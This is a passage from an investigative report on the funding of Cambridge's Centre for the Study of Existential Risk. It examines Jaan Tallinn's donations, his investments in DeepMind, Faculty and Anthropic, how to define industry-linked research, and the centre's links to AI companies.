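### How much of the money was Tallinn's?

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Tie to Tallinn |
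|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2015–Sep 2018 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2,744,668 | Managing Extreme Technological Risk | None known |
| Agreed Dec 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | £10 million over ten years | The separate Leverhulme Centre | None known, though the proposal came from CSER |
| Agreed Mar 2018 | Isaac Newton Trust | £668,145 over five years | Salaries | None known |
| 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $40,000 and $50,000 | General support | Almost certainly his money |
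| Dec 2019–Nov 2022 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $1,606,435 | A Science of Global Risk | None known |
| 2020 and 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20,000 and $37,000 | BERI's collaboration with CSER | His money |
| 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $145,000 | General support | His money |
| 2021 | EA Funds | $6,917 | Research assistant for AI work | He gave to the same fund, probably afterwards |
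| 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $1,000,000 | General work, including the director's post | He co-founded FLI and had given to it |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $280,000 | AI: Futures and Responsibility | His money |
| By 2025 | Carl Feinberg | "Multi-million-dollar" | Endowed professorship | None known |
| Around 2019–2024 | BERI | Not published | Not published | Partly his money |
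| Around 2019–2024 | Hauser-Raspe, Blavatnik and Grantham foundations, Luke Ding and others | Not published | Not published | None known for those named |

The published amounts, excluding the Leverhulme and Feinberg money, come to about $6.8 million if the Isaac Newton Trust's grant was worth roughly $900,000. Tallinn's share is $572,000, or about 8%. It would be 23% if every dollar of FLI's grant had also come from him, which is very unlikely. Adding Feinberg's gift would lower both percentages.

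Nobody can calculate Tallinn's share of CSER's income from these sums. Several other donors gave unknown amounts, which would make his share smaller, though he may also have given money privately or through BERI, which would make it larger. Calculating it would require the centre's yearly accounts, with each gift traced to its original donor.

Even a rough percentage for Tallinn's share of the AI funding would be misleading. His $280,000 is about 2% of the total if the Leverhulme grant counts as funding for the same research, but he gave nearly all of the money with a published amount if only gifts made specifically to CSER's own AI work count. The true share must lie between these figures, and it depends mostly on how much of the joint programme the Leverhulme Centre was paying for.

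## What makes research industry-linked rather than donor-linked?

The amount Tallinn gave matters more if his money tied CSER to the AI companies he invested in than if he was an ordinary donor. Research on AI is industry-linked if it is tied to AI companies through their money, staff, data, computing power or governance, or through a funder's financial interest in them. It is donor-linked if it depends on private givers who may have views and influence but don't act for a company. A donor who owns AI shares could fit both descriptions, so it helps to break the distinction into six tests.

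1. Does a company pay? This is the easiest tie to see, and researchers who hope for another grant have a reason not to annoy the company.
2. Does the funder hold shares whose value the findings could affect? A shareholder gains and loses along with the company, even if the company knows nothing about the gift.
3. Did the funder's wealth come from the industry under study, even if the funder has since sold up? Former owners no longer profit from good news, but they may keep their friends in the industry and its way of seeing things.
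4. Does the funder have a say over topics, hiring or publication? A funder without one can still choose whom to support, but can't do much about what they write afterwards.
5. Do company staff co-write papers, advise the researchers, or move in and out of the research group? They can bring a company's assumptions with them without any money changing hands. A researcher who wants a company job may also be careful about criticising the company.
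6. Does the work need a company's data, models or computing power? If so, the company can stop a study by refusing access.

A donor with no connection to any company can still have a say over hiring or publication, so that test measures how much influence a funder has. The other five help show whether that influence might serve a company.

### How scholars have drawn the line

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco company's effort to recruit sympathetic scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla checked whether computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the professors who had published at least one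 paper on AI's ethics or social effects between January 2015 and April 2020, 58% had received such funding.

That is 19 of 33 professors. Another 16 had published too little about their funding to judge, so the share for all 49 could be from 39% to 71%. Funding counted if it came at any point in a professor's career, even for work unrelated to ethics. When Abdalla and Abdalla added PhD funding, internships, consulting and past jobs, the count rose to 32 of 33, or 97%.

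Of the 83 AI professors with known funding, 48 (58%) had received company money, the same percentage as among the ethics researchers. This is good evidence that company money is common in computer science at elite universities, but it doesn't show that companies single out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that the money can distort research even without any intention to influence academics, and they don't claim to have proved such an intention.

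A private shareholder's gift wouldn't have counted as company money in these statistics. But Abdalla and Abdalla also object to the advice that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, received on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund, so their argument extends beyond company money to some private philanthropy.

Newer studies get very different figures because they count different things. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted a paper as industry-funded only if it acknowledged industry funding. About 10% of papers at ten top AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 did so. They classed a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. By that rule, a technology billionaire's charitable foundation would not be industry, however many shares it held.

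Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at where authors worked, not at funding. Of 58,687 papers on natural language processing, 28% had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. They treat any such job as a conflict of interest, meaning an interest that tends to make someone's judgement less reliable, whether or not the person acts on it.

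Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues focus on hidden industry ties in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026). They checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the 295 disclosed a tie to industry. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. The method can't detect unrestricted gifts, share ownership or board seats, which are the ties most likely to matter with a rich donor.

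Dependence on company technology is even more widespread. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues sampled 100 papers from a 2022 language processing conference and found that 87 used at least one pre-trained model, and that companies had made nearly all of these models. They warn that this reliance doesn't prove companies have captured the field. But it matters for independence because, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out, academics can be formally free and still lack the computing power to check claims about the most advanced systems. Someone testing whether a model is dangerous will probably need company models or large amounts of computing power, though a philosopher writing about extinction may not.

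### Does sponsorship change results?

The best evidence that industry sponsorship is linked to research findings comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covered 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by sponsor. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have results in favour of the sponsor's product. If half of the other studies had such results, about 64% of the company-sponsored ones would. Company-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to have a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

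Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern among trials with some industry sponsorship. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding.

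The comparison with drug-industry funding only partly applies to an individual's gift for research on policy or philosophy. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most trial reports declare their funding, and that trials in one area are often similar enough to compare. The sponsor also clearly wants a particular result. A paper on AI governance has no result comparable to whether a drug works, and it may be hard to say which conclusion would help an AI shareholder. Drug companies also often run the trials themselves, whereas a donor may only give money.

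The Cochrane review also compared company sponsorship with every other kind of sponsorship. A philanthropist's gift would have been in the comparison group, so the review can't show that such gifts bias research.

But the mismatch between results and conclusions is worrying for a centre like CSER, because papers on policy and philosophy are mostly interpretation, and there is usually no trial data to check it against.

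Funders can also change a field by choosing whom to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose views already suit them, without interfering in their work. The money helps these researchers publish and win promotion, so their views become more prominent although nobody has lied or changed their mind. A donor who sincerely fears AI and funds people who agree could have the same effect, with no company involved.

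### What journals and Cambridge require

Medical journals have long dealt with such problems, and many follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* requires authors to declare anything that might bias their work or appear to, including jobs, consultancies and shares. They must also name their sponsors and explain the sponsors' role in designing the study, analysing the data and writing the report. ICMJE's form covers a 36-month period for grants, consulting and similar ties, according to *Declaration of competing interests*, guidance from EASE, an association of science editors.

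The ICMJE tells authors not to sign agreements that let a sponsor, whether a company or a non-profit, interfere with their analysis or publication. If a funder has a financial interest in the outcome, editors may ask the authors to sign a statement taking full responsibility for the data and analysis.

These rules are stricter about authors' shares than about donors' shares. An author would have to declare owning part of an AI company. If the author's donor owned part of one, the author would have to name the donor and explain the donor's role, but wouldn't clearly have to mention the donor's investments.

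Disclosure also depends on authors being willing to do it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes a 2024 article on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had company ties. The five included a Meta vice president and several company co-founders.

Universities can vet a gift before any research begins. The University of Cambridge's *Handling and acceptance of donations* reproduces the 2001 ethical guidelines that were in force when Tallinn made his seed gift. They required the university to consider whether a gift would limit freedom of inquiry or "create unacceptable conflicts of interest for the University". A committee advised on gifts above £1 million and on those likely to attract significant public interest. Tallinn's £60,000 was far below that threshold, so it may have received little detailed scrutiny, although the guidelines still applied.

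Under the University of Cambridge's current *Procedures for Handling Donations* (2025), a payment isn't a donation if the funder controls academic appointments or gets privileged access to results. Donors may still choose the purpose of a gift. A department head can accept up to £100,000 in total from one donor, the Vice-Chancellor must approve anything above that, and a committee considers gifts of £4 million or more.

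Department heads also have a checklist that covers the industry the money came from. It rules out most tobacco money and lists defence, gambling, palm oil and social media, but not AI, as examples of industries that might damage the university's reputation. One general principle is that the results should have no commercial value for the donor. This is probably about patents and products, but it could arguably apply to a shareholder whose investment might gain from the findings.

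Outsiders can also do some checking, because Cambridge is a public authority and must disclose the source and amount of a donation on request, unless an exemption applies.

### Three invented gifts

Suppose a university centre has planned a study of AI regulation and needs £500,000. An AI company offers the whole sum with no conditions. So does an investor who made a fortune in shipping and now owns £50 million of shares in an AI company. An entrepreneur who founded and sold an online payments business, and owns no AI shares, also offers the money but wants to choose the researcher.

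| Test | AI company | Current shareholder | Founder who has sold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company pays | Yes | No | No |
| The findings could affect the funder's shares | Yes, in effect, since they could affect the company itself | Yes | No |
| The funder's wealth came from AI | Yes | No | No |
| The funder has a say over topics, hiring or publication | No | No | Yes, over hiring |
| Company staff take part | No | No | No |
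| The work needs company data, models or computing power | No | No | No |

The company's grant is industry-linked on any sensible definition. The lack of conditions helps limit the company's influence, and some organisations insist on it. One is the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies helped to found. According to *Regulating Reality* (2025), whose author works there, the partnership accepts its main corporate funding only as general support, to stop funders from having undue influence on its agenda. But the centre will know that the company can still decide not to give again.

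A donor who owns shares in an AI company is difficult to classify. If the study led to a regulation that cut the company's value by 1%, a donor with £50 million of shares would lose £500,000, as much as the gift. One study is unlikely to do that, but the donor would still have a financial reason to prefer some findings to others, and the researchers might not know it. A donor with £5,000 of shares would lose only £50, which is too little to give them such a reason.

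The founder's gift is donor-linked, even though the founder wants more control than the other two donors. Cambridge wouldn't count the money as a donation if it came with that much control. Research without industry ties therefore isn't necessarily independent. Tallinn's Skype money resembles the founder's, but his AI investments make him more like the shareholder.

### How broad should the definition be?

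A broad definition would count the shareholder's gift as industry-linked, because the incentive is much the same whether the money comes from a company or its owner. Owners could easily get around a narrow definition by giving through a foundation. Google used similar reasoning when, as Abdalla and Abdalla recount, it questioned a campaign group's criticism of the company because Oracle, another technology company, was funding the group.

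Visible payments are also a poor guide to total funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs and could find only 14% of the editors' years of company funding in public records.

A very broad definition of "industry-linked" covers almost everyone. If 97% of AI-ethics professors with known funding have financial ties to technology companies, the label doesn't help distinguish between them, and banning everyone it covers would exclude much of the available expertise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, rejects a blanket exclusion of anyone with past company connections as impractical and undesirable. It would instead require evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose conflicts and avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess.

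Defenders of a narrow definition can add that donors' beliefs and investments are different problems, since selling shares in AI companies wouldn't change a donor's opinions about AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for using public information to detect loss of control over AI, favours philanthropic money because it can be fully independent of AI companies, but warns that philanthropists aren't democratically accountable and bring their own assumptions about AI risk. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that ideological ones are harder to identify and contain.

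The case for the narrow definition is convincing for a donor's beliefs and for wealth from other industries, but not for shares the donor still owns. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a proposal that falls between the two definitions. It recommends that a lead auditor hold no direct stake in the AI company under audit, while others on the team may hold shares if they disclose them. Researchers aren't auditors, and a donor is a step further removed, so a ban on gifts from shareholders would be excessive. But a large current holding should count as an industry link, and the centre should disclose it. The strength of the link depends on how much the donor owned, when they owned it, and whether the research could plausibly have affected its value.

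## What stake did Tallinn have in AI companies while he funded the centre?

Tallinn owned shares in DeepMind while CSER was spending his seed money, and he has owned shares in Anthropic since 2021, the year he gave to the centre again. In between, he owned part of Faculty, a smaller British AI company. His Anthropic shares may now be worth about $18 billion, so he has a far larger financial stake in AI today than he did when CSER began.

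### Skype, cryptocurrency and then AI

Tallinn's first fortune came from Skype, so he could have paid for CSER's first activities without ever investing in AI.

Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reports that Tallinn kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency by 2020 and cites an estimate that he was worth $900 million in 2019. AI shares were probably a fairly small part of what he owned at that point, and he could have lost them all and stayed very rich.

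As far as anyone can tell, Tallinn's seed gift was mainly Skype money. After Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, Forbes put his fortune at about $20 billion, most of which is probably Anthropic shares. If he made a large gift to CSER next year, the money could easily come from his AI investments.

### DeepMind

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. The company started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, calls him a former "investor director", which usually means someone who has a board seat because of an investment.

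Tallinn's profiles don't give the date of his investment in DeepMind. In April 2026, he told Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, that he had known DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis since about 2011. He probably invested then or soon afterwards, around the time of the taxi ride with Price.

The overlap with CSER doesn't depend on the exact date. CSER was using Tallinn's gift by August 2013 and still had some of it in April 2014. Unless he sold his DeepMind shares early, which is hard to do with a private company, he owned them for at least part of that time. He very probably also owned them when he made the gift, since few people would call him an early investor if he had invested just before the sale.

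A board seat is a stronger tie than shares alone, because directors of a British company have a legal duty to promote its success. If Tallinn was already on the board in 2012, he had that duty to a company trying to build advanced AI while he was helping to set up a centre that warned about it.

CSER's first researchers started 20 months after Google bought DeepMind, so their findings could not have changed what Tallinn got for his shares. His stake in DeepMind could only have affected earlier decisions, such as which risks the founders chose to emphasise.

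Tallinn's worry about superhuman AI probably led him to invest in DeepMind. He told Hsu that meeting Yudkowsky in 2009 had convinced him, and DeepMind didn't exist yet. Kahn writes that the investment first made Tallinn worry, which would mean the idea for CSER came partly from inside the industry, but Kahn almost certainly has the order backwards.

Tallinn stayed on good terms with the people at DeepMind after Google's purchase ended his financial interest in the company. He told Hsu that he had a lot of respect for Hassabis and generally got on well with the leaders of the top AI companies, though he hadn't spoken to OpenAI's Sam Altman for about two years.

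### Faculty and the smaller investments

Tallinn's best-documented AI holding between his investments in DeepMind and Anthropic was in Faculty, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. He was one of its first investors, and in 2020 his investment company, Metaplanet, owned just under 9% of it. Kahn found this figure in Faculty's official filings.

Tallinn also donated cryptocurrency to Faculty, giving 350 ether (then worth about $434,000) in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins (then worth about $316,000) in March 2020. The money was for research on making AI fair, private, robust and explainable, and Faculty's chief executive said it had helped the company hire several experts in AI safety. Tallinn reasoned that people who can understand today's systems have a better chance of controlling a much smarter one.

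The two gifts came to $750,000, more than all of Tallinn's known gifts to CSER up to 2021. It is also unusual to give money to a company you partly own. Tallinn held almost 9% of the shares, so on paper he would have kept up to about $67,000 of the value. That is trivial for someone so rich, but it shows he didn't keep his giving separate from his investing.

Faculty matters less here than DeepMind or Anthropic because it mostly applied AI to clients' problems, such as forecasting the supply of ventilators during the pandemic. But it had several British government contracts, and CSER was advising governments on AI. Strict rules on how the state could use AI would have affected Faculty's business.

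Kahn also calls Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI but doesn't say what he contributed. OpenAI began as a non-profit, which has no shareholders, so his backing may have been a donation. When Hsu asked him in spring 2024 whether he was the world's greatest AI investor, Tallinn said no, and named only DeepMind and Anthropic as notable AI investments.

Tallinn also has many smaller stakes. Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a 2023 podcast episode, puts the number of startups he has invested in at nearly 180, including dozens that build products with AI and about half a dozen that do fundamental AI research. Any list of his AI holdings is therefore probably incomplete.

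### Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. A lead investor usually puts in one of the largest amounts and negotiates the terms, but the amount Tallinn invested isn't public. He told Hsu in 2026 that he had turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would be a conflict of interest and get in the way of his work with the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

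In the 2024 interview, Tallinn said he was "always like a small investor" in AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with his leading Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. His description is more believable if he was comparing himself with later investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total Anthropic had raised by October 2026 at $141 billion, and the whole 2021 round was less than 0.1% of that. But in 2021 Anthropic was a new company and needed someone to invest first.

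Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The IPO was worth $81.3 billion and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Faisal (2026) in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) rounds the IPO's size to $81 billion in Fortune's *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*.

There is no confirmed figure for Tallinn's stake. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, gives a reported value of $18 billion but doesn't explain where the number comes from. Hsu had suggested $10 billion that April, an estimate he got by asking an AI, and Tallinn neither confirmed nor denied it.

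The $18 billion figure for Tallinn's Anthropic stake is plausible. It would be about 1.2% of the company, and it fits the Forbes estimate of his total fortune. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* puts the founders only slightly higher. A company going public in the US must name its directors and anyone who owns more than 5% of its voting shares, so someone with 1.2% and no board seat can stay off that list.

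A stake of that size doesn't give him much control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the listing, a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so Tallinn couldn't outvote them even if every other shareholder sided with him. A separate trust generally chooses a majority of the board. When Hsu asked whether he had influenced Anthropic's decision to delay releasing a powerful model called Claude Mythos, Tallinn said he hadn't done so directly, and that individual shareholders had less say as the company grew.

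### Which holdings overlapped with which gifts?

| Date | AI holdings | Gifts to CSER |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | None known; he sells his Skype shares | CSER doesn't exist yet |
| 2012–2013 | DeepMind | Seed gift |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | CSER is still spending the seed gift |
| 2018–2020 | Faculty, just under 9% in 2020 | $90,000 in 2019, almost certainly his money, and $20,000 in 2020 |
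| 2021 | Anthropic; he leads the $124 million round | $182,000 |
| 2024 | Anthropic | $280,000 for AI: Futures and Responsibility |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, reportedly about $18 billion | None known since 2024 |

The 2020 and 2021 figures include money for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's collaboration with CSER. The table leaves out Tallinn's smaller AI investments, whose dates aren't public.

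The 2024 gift raises a more serious question than the seed gift because by then CSER had researchers working on AI, the gift funded their programme, and Tallinn owned part of a company that AI regulation could affect. His stake was probably already worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, which would make a 1.2% stake worth about $740 million.

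Based on the reported figure, a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would now cost Tallinn $180 million, more than 200 times his known gifts to CSER, even if the seed gift was the larger amount. No single paper is likely to cause such a fall, but Tallinn has far more at stake in Anthropic than in CSER.

Cambridge's information about his holdings is also out of date. His profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) describes him as a former investor in and director of DeepMind but doesn't mention Anthropic, his largest known AI holding. It also lists his seat on a European Commission expert group as current, while SCAI lists it as a past role. The profile probably hasn't been updated since before he invested in Anthropic.

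### Why invest in companies he thinks are dangerous?

Tallinn told Hsu in 2024 that people often asked him why he invests in AI companies. He said he does it to have a voice in them and to displace investors who don't care about the danger, but wants to stay a small investor to avoid speeding the companies up. According to Cognitive Revolution, he similarly wants to back the teams he thinks are most likely to make AI safe, and to have a say in companies that might take too many risks.

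Tallinn may well have helped Anthropic to raise more money, or to raise it sooner, because he led its first round and a well-known lead investor makes it easier to attract others. This weakens the argument about displacing other investors, which assumes that a company will raise the same amount whatever he does, so that every dollar he puts in replaces one from somebody who might push for faster progress.

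There is little public evidence that he has gained much influence either. When Hsu asked whether he went to Anthropic's offices and told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop, Tallinn said he didn't try because it wouldn't work. He said in 2026 that he couldn't make any of the companies do something they didn't want to. He might still persuade people in private, and Amodei may be more willing to listen to an early investor than to a stranger.

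Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, has had doubts about the company himself. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that starting another one was also "proliferation". He told Hsu in 2026 that Hassabis had once hoped to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and use the lead to work on safety. Tallinn thinks the plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and others joined the race, which made slowing down harder.

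Tallinn's reasoning makes sense for someone who believes that these companies will exist anyway, but the results so far do little to support his reasons. He was still investing in AI companies in 2024, although he had handed most of the work to a full-time team.

### What Tallinn has asked governments and companies to do

In March 2023 Tallinn signed an FLI open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, but they didn't stop. He told Hsu in 2026 that FLI had debated the wording and set a deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause would happen unless governments stepped in.

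By spring 2024, he was calling experiments at the frontier "completely reckless". He also had a list of six policies:

- certified data centres for training the most advanced AI
- limits on how fast AI systems can run
- laws that make whoever can most easily fix a problem liable for it
- labels on AI output, so that people can't confuse it with human work
- committees with the power to veto projects
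- a way to switch AI off worldwide

In October 2025 he signed another FLI statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In April 2026 he told Hsu that lobbying had made little progress with the US administration, so he was now putting more effort into building public demand for rules.

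He went further in a BBC interview in early December 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic's listing. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he expected human extinction within a few years if people don't keep AI under control. He said AI was helping to build more AI and "that process needs to stop". He wanted a moratorium on further training but thought people could keep using current models. He also approved of the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

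### Would his proposals raise or lower the value of his shares?

A warning that AI could kill everyone can also advertise the product, because it implies that AI is extraordinarily powerful. Dina notes that some critics see such predictions as hype. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) also reports the complaint that big developers want rules to protect their lead. These critics were talking about the AI industry in general, part of which Tallinn owns.

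Tallinn told Hsu that admitting the danger also helps AI bosses recruit, because many talented researchers believe the danger is real and don't want to work for someone who dismisses it. He still thought that many of the bosses were sincere.

Some of his proposals could help established companies. Certifying a data centre would be easier for a company with billions of dollars than for a new one. The pause proposed in 2023 might have helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was better than any model Anthropic had. The moratorium he wants now could help Anthropic stay among the leaders. If nobody could train a better model, it could go on selling its existing ones with little risk of being overtaken.

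Other items on his list would probably hurt it. Liability laws would tend to be most expensive for the companies with the most customers, and a speed limit would make their products less useful.

A moratorium would probably do much more damage. Investors who value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion are paying mainly for growth they expect from better models. Mowshowitz, who read the company's filing closely, concludes that its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Tallinn wants to stop the use of AI to improve AI. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, much of which would be hard to justify if it couldn't train new models. If its shares fell by half, Tallinn would lose about $9 billion, based on the reported figure.

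So the moratorium would very likely make him poorer, which is good but not conclusive evidence that he isn't just promoting his shares. He risks little by asking for a moratorium if no government is going to impose one, and he told the BBC that no government had yet understood what was coming. Meanwhile, the warning may still make Anthropic's technology sound impressive.

His support for blocking the release of an Anthropic model is harder to explain as self-interest, because the government had actually blocked it. A critic could still say that a model too dangerous to release is the best advertisement. Almost anything he says about AI can be read as either self-interested or sincere, so his public statements aren't enough to establish his motives.

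Tallinn's worry about AI came before his shares, which offers some reassurance. But the shares could still affect his judgement on narrower questions, such as which companies deserve trust. In April 2026 he praised Anthropic for holding back Mythos, calling the decision the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies won't regulate themselves. He may well be right, but he had a very large stake in Anthropic, and listeners can't know whether he would have been as generous without it.

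A conflict of interest doesn't depend on motive. Tallinn applied this standard to himself when he refused the Anthropic board seat, since the two roles could conflict even if he didn't expect to behave badly. Owning shares can create the same conflict without a board seat. He told Hsu that financial interest was the most obvious reason why some people dismiss the dangers of AI. If it can have that effect, it could also make a shareholder who worries about AI too relaxed about the company he has invested in.

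## Has the centre had money, co-authors or staff from AI companies?

CSER has worked closely with people at AI companies, but none of its named funders builds AI systems. Its closest links to company money seem to be a gift from a venture firm that invests in AI and part of a grant that Elon Musk helped fund. Its strongest tie to a company is a 2018 report its researchers wrote with three people from OpenAI.

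### A founder's venture firm

None of the ten funders whom Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked for supporting CSER from 2019 to 2024 is an AI developer, though a company could be among the benefactors they didn't name. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the report written with OpenAI staff, acknowledges a single grant, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which covered part of the work. OpenAI presumably also paid its own staff while they worked on the report, which helped CSER's research but didn't add to its income.

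Ahren Innovation Capital, one of the ten, is a Cambridge venture firm. The Org's *Martin Rees* lists Rees, who co-founded CSER, as a founding partner. Alice Newcombe-Ellis started the firm and persuaded eight Cambridge researchers and entrepreneurs to join her. According to BioSpace's *Ahren Fund to Invest $10 Million in Cambridge Epigenetix*, each of the eight invested a significant amount of their own money and would help run the fund. Another of the eight was Zoubin Ghahramani, whom Cambridge chose to lead the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with Price.

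Ahren's first investments included a biotech company, but Endpoints News' *Illustrious Cambridge scientists join forces with $129M fund* lists "the brain and AI" as one of Ahren's four fields. Two business directories, Motherbase and StartupIntros, include AI21 Labs, which develops language models, and Graphcore, which designs AI chips, among Ahren's holdings. Such directories aren't very reliable and often copy from one another. These two give no dates for the investments, so Ahren may have made them after its gift to CSER.

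If the directories are right, Rees has had an indirect stake in AI companies. It was probably small, since AI was only part of what Ahren invested in and the fund had many other investors. Growth Business' *Superstar scientist fund Ahren closes over £200m to invest in tech startups* lists Sky, Aviva and Unilever among them. Still, two of CSER's three founders have put money into AI, one directly and one through a firm that also supported the centre.

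Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thank Ahren without mentioning that Rees was a partner there. The notice was short and Rees's role was no secret, but anyone who read it would take Ahren for an outside supporter. CSER also hasn't published the size of the gift, which could have paid for a researcher or only for minor expenses such as train travel.

### How much of Elon Musk's $10 million reached CSER?

In January 2015, after a Future of Life Institute (FLI) conference in Puerto Rico, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial. Some of it went to a joint project of CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In July, CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) announced that the two would share the grant, and named Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as the sources of the money.

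FLI planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's gift on the first round of grants. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Nearly 300 teams applied. A review panel made the final decisions, and FLI funded 37 projects. The joint project got $1.5 million. If the two donors funded it in proportion to their contributions, Musk paid about $1.25 million.

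CSER's share was probably much smaller than FHI's. FLI listed the grant under Nick Bostrom at Oxford, and the University of Oxford said in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that it would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists three papers and two workshops from the project's first year. Bostrom and his FHI colleagues Toby Ord and Stuart Armstrong wrote the papers, and both workshops were in Oxford. Kumar mentions Cambridge only because it was setting up the Leverhulme Centre, which had separate funding.

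The joint grant may also have helped pay for the 2018 report. FHI and CSER shared the grant and jointly organised the workshop that led to the report, and the only grant acknowledged in the report came from FLI. But FLI had made other grants, so the money may have come from one of those.

Musk wasn't running an AI laboratory when he made the donation, although Tesla was working on self-driving cars. On 11 December, five months after CSER announced the joint grant, the Future of Life Institute (2015) published OpenAI's founding announcement, which named Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Because Musk required FLI to spread his money evenly over three years, he was co-chair for much of the time that researchers were spending it. He resigned in February 2018, the month the malicious-use report came out.

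OpenAI didn't announce a profit-making arm until March 2019, so Musk had no OpenAI shares for the research to affect. He didn't start his own AI company, xAI, until 2023. He still had a reason to care about how the public and governments saw OpenAI.

The proposal Musk helped to fund included a warning that "unregulated and unconstrained development" could be dangerous, and a promise to develop and test policies for governments and industry. If Musk wanted to protect a future AI business from regulation, this was a strange project to fund, though he might have hoped for rules that suited him.

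### Advisers, affiliates and departing staff

CSER's first advisers were nearly all academics. *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2013), a repost of the founders' December 2012 introduction, lists 23 of them, none with a post at an AI company. The closest is Hermann Hauser, co-founder of the venture firm Amadeus Capital Partners. The Hauser-Raspe Foundation, which later donated to CSER, is probably his family's.

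The introduction describes Tallinn only as a co-founder of Skype, although he very probably owned DeepMind shares by then. A list of advisers' main jobs can therefore leave out their most important ties to AI companies.

Musk joined the advisory board later. In its undated welcome, CSER mentioned SpaceX, Tesla and his comments on the risks of advanced AI, but not OpenAI, so he probably joined before OpenAI was founded in December 2015. CSER also added academics, including the philosopher Peter Singer and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. By January 2025 Musk was no longer on the board, but Rees and Tallinn were.

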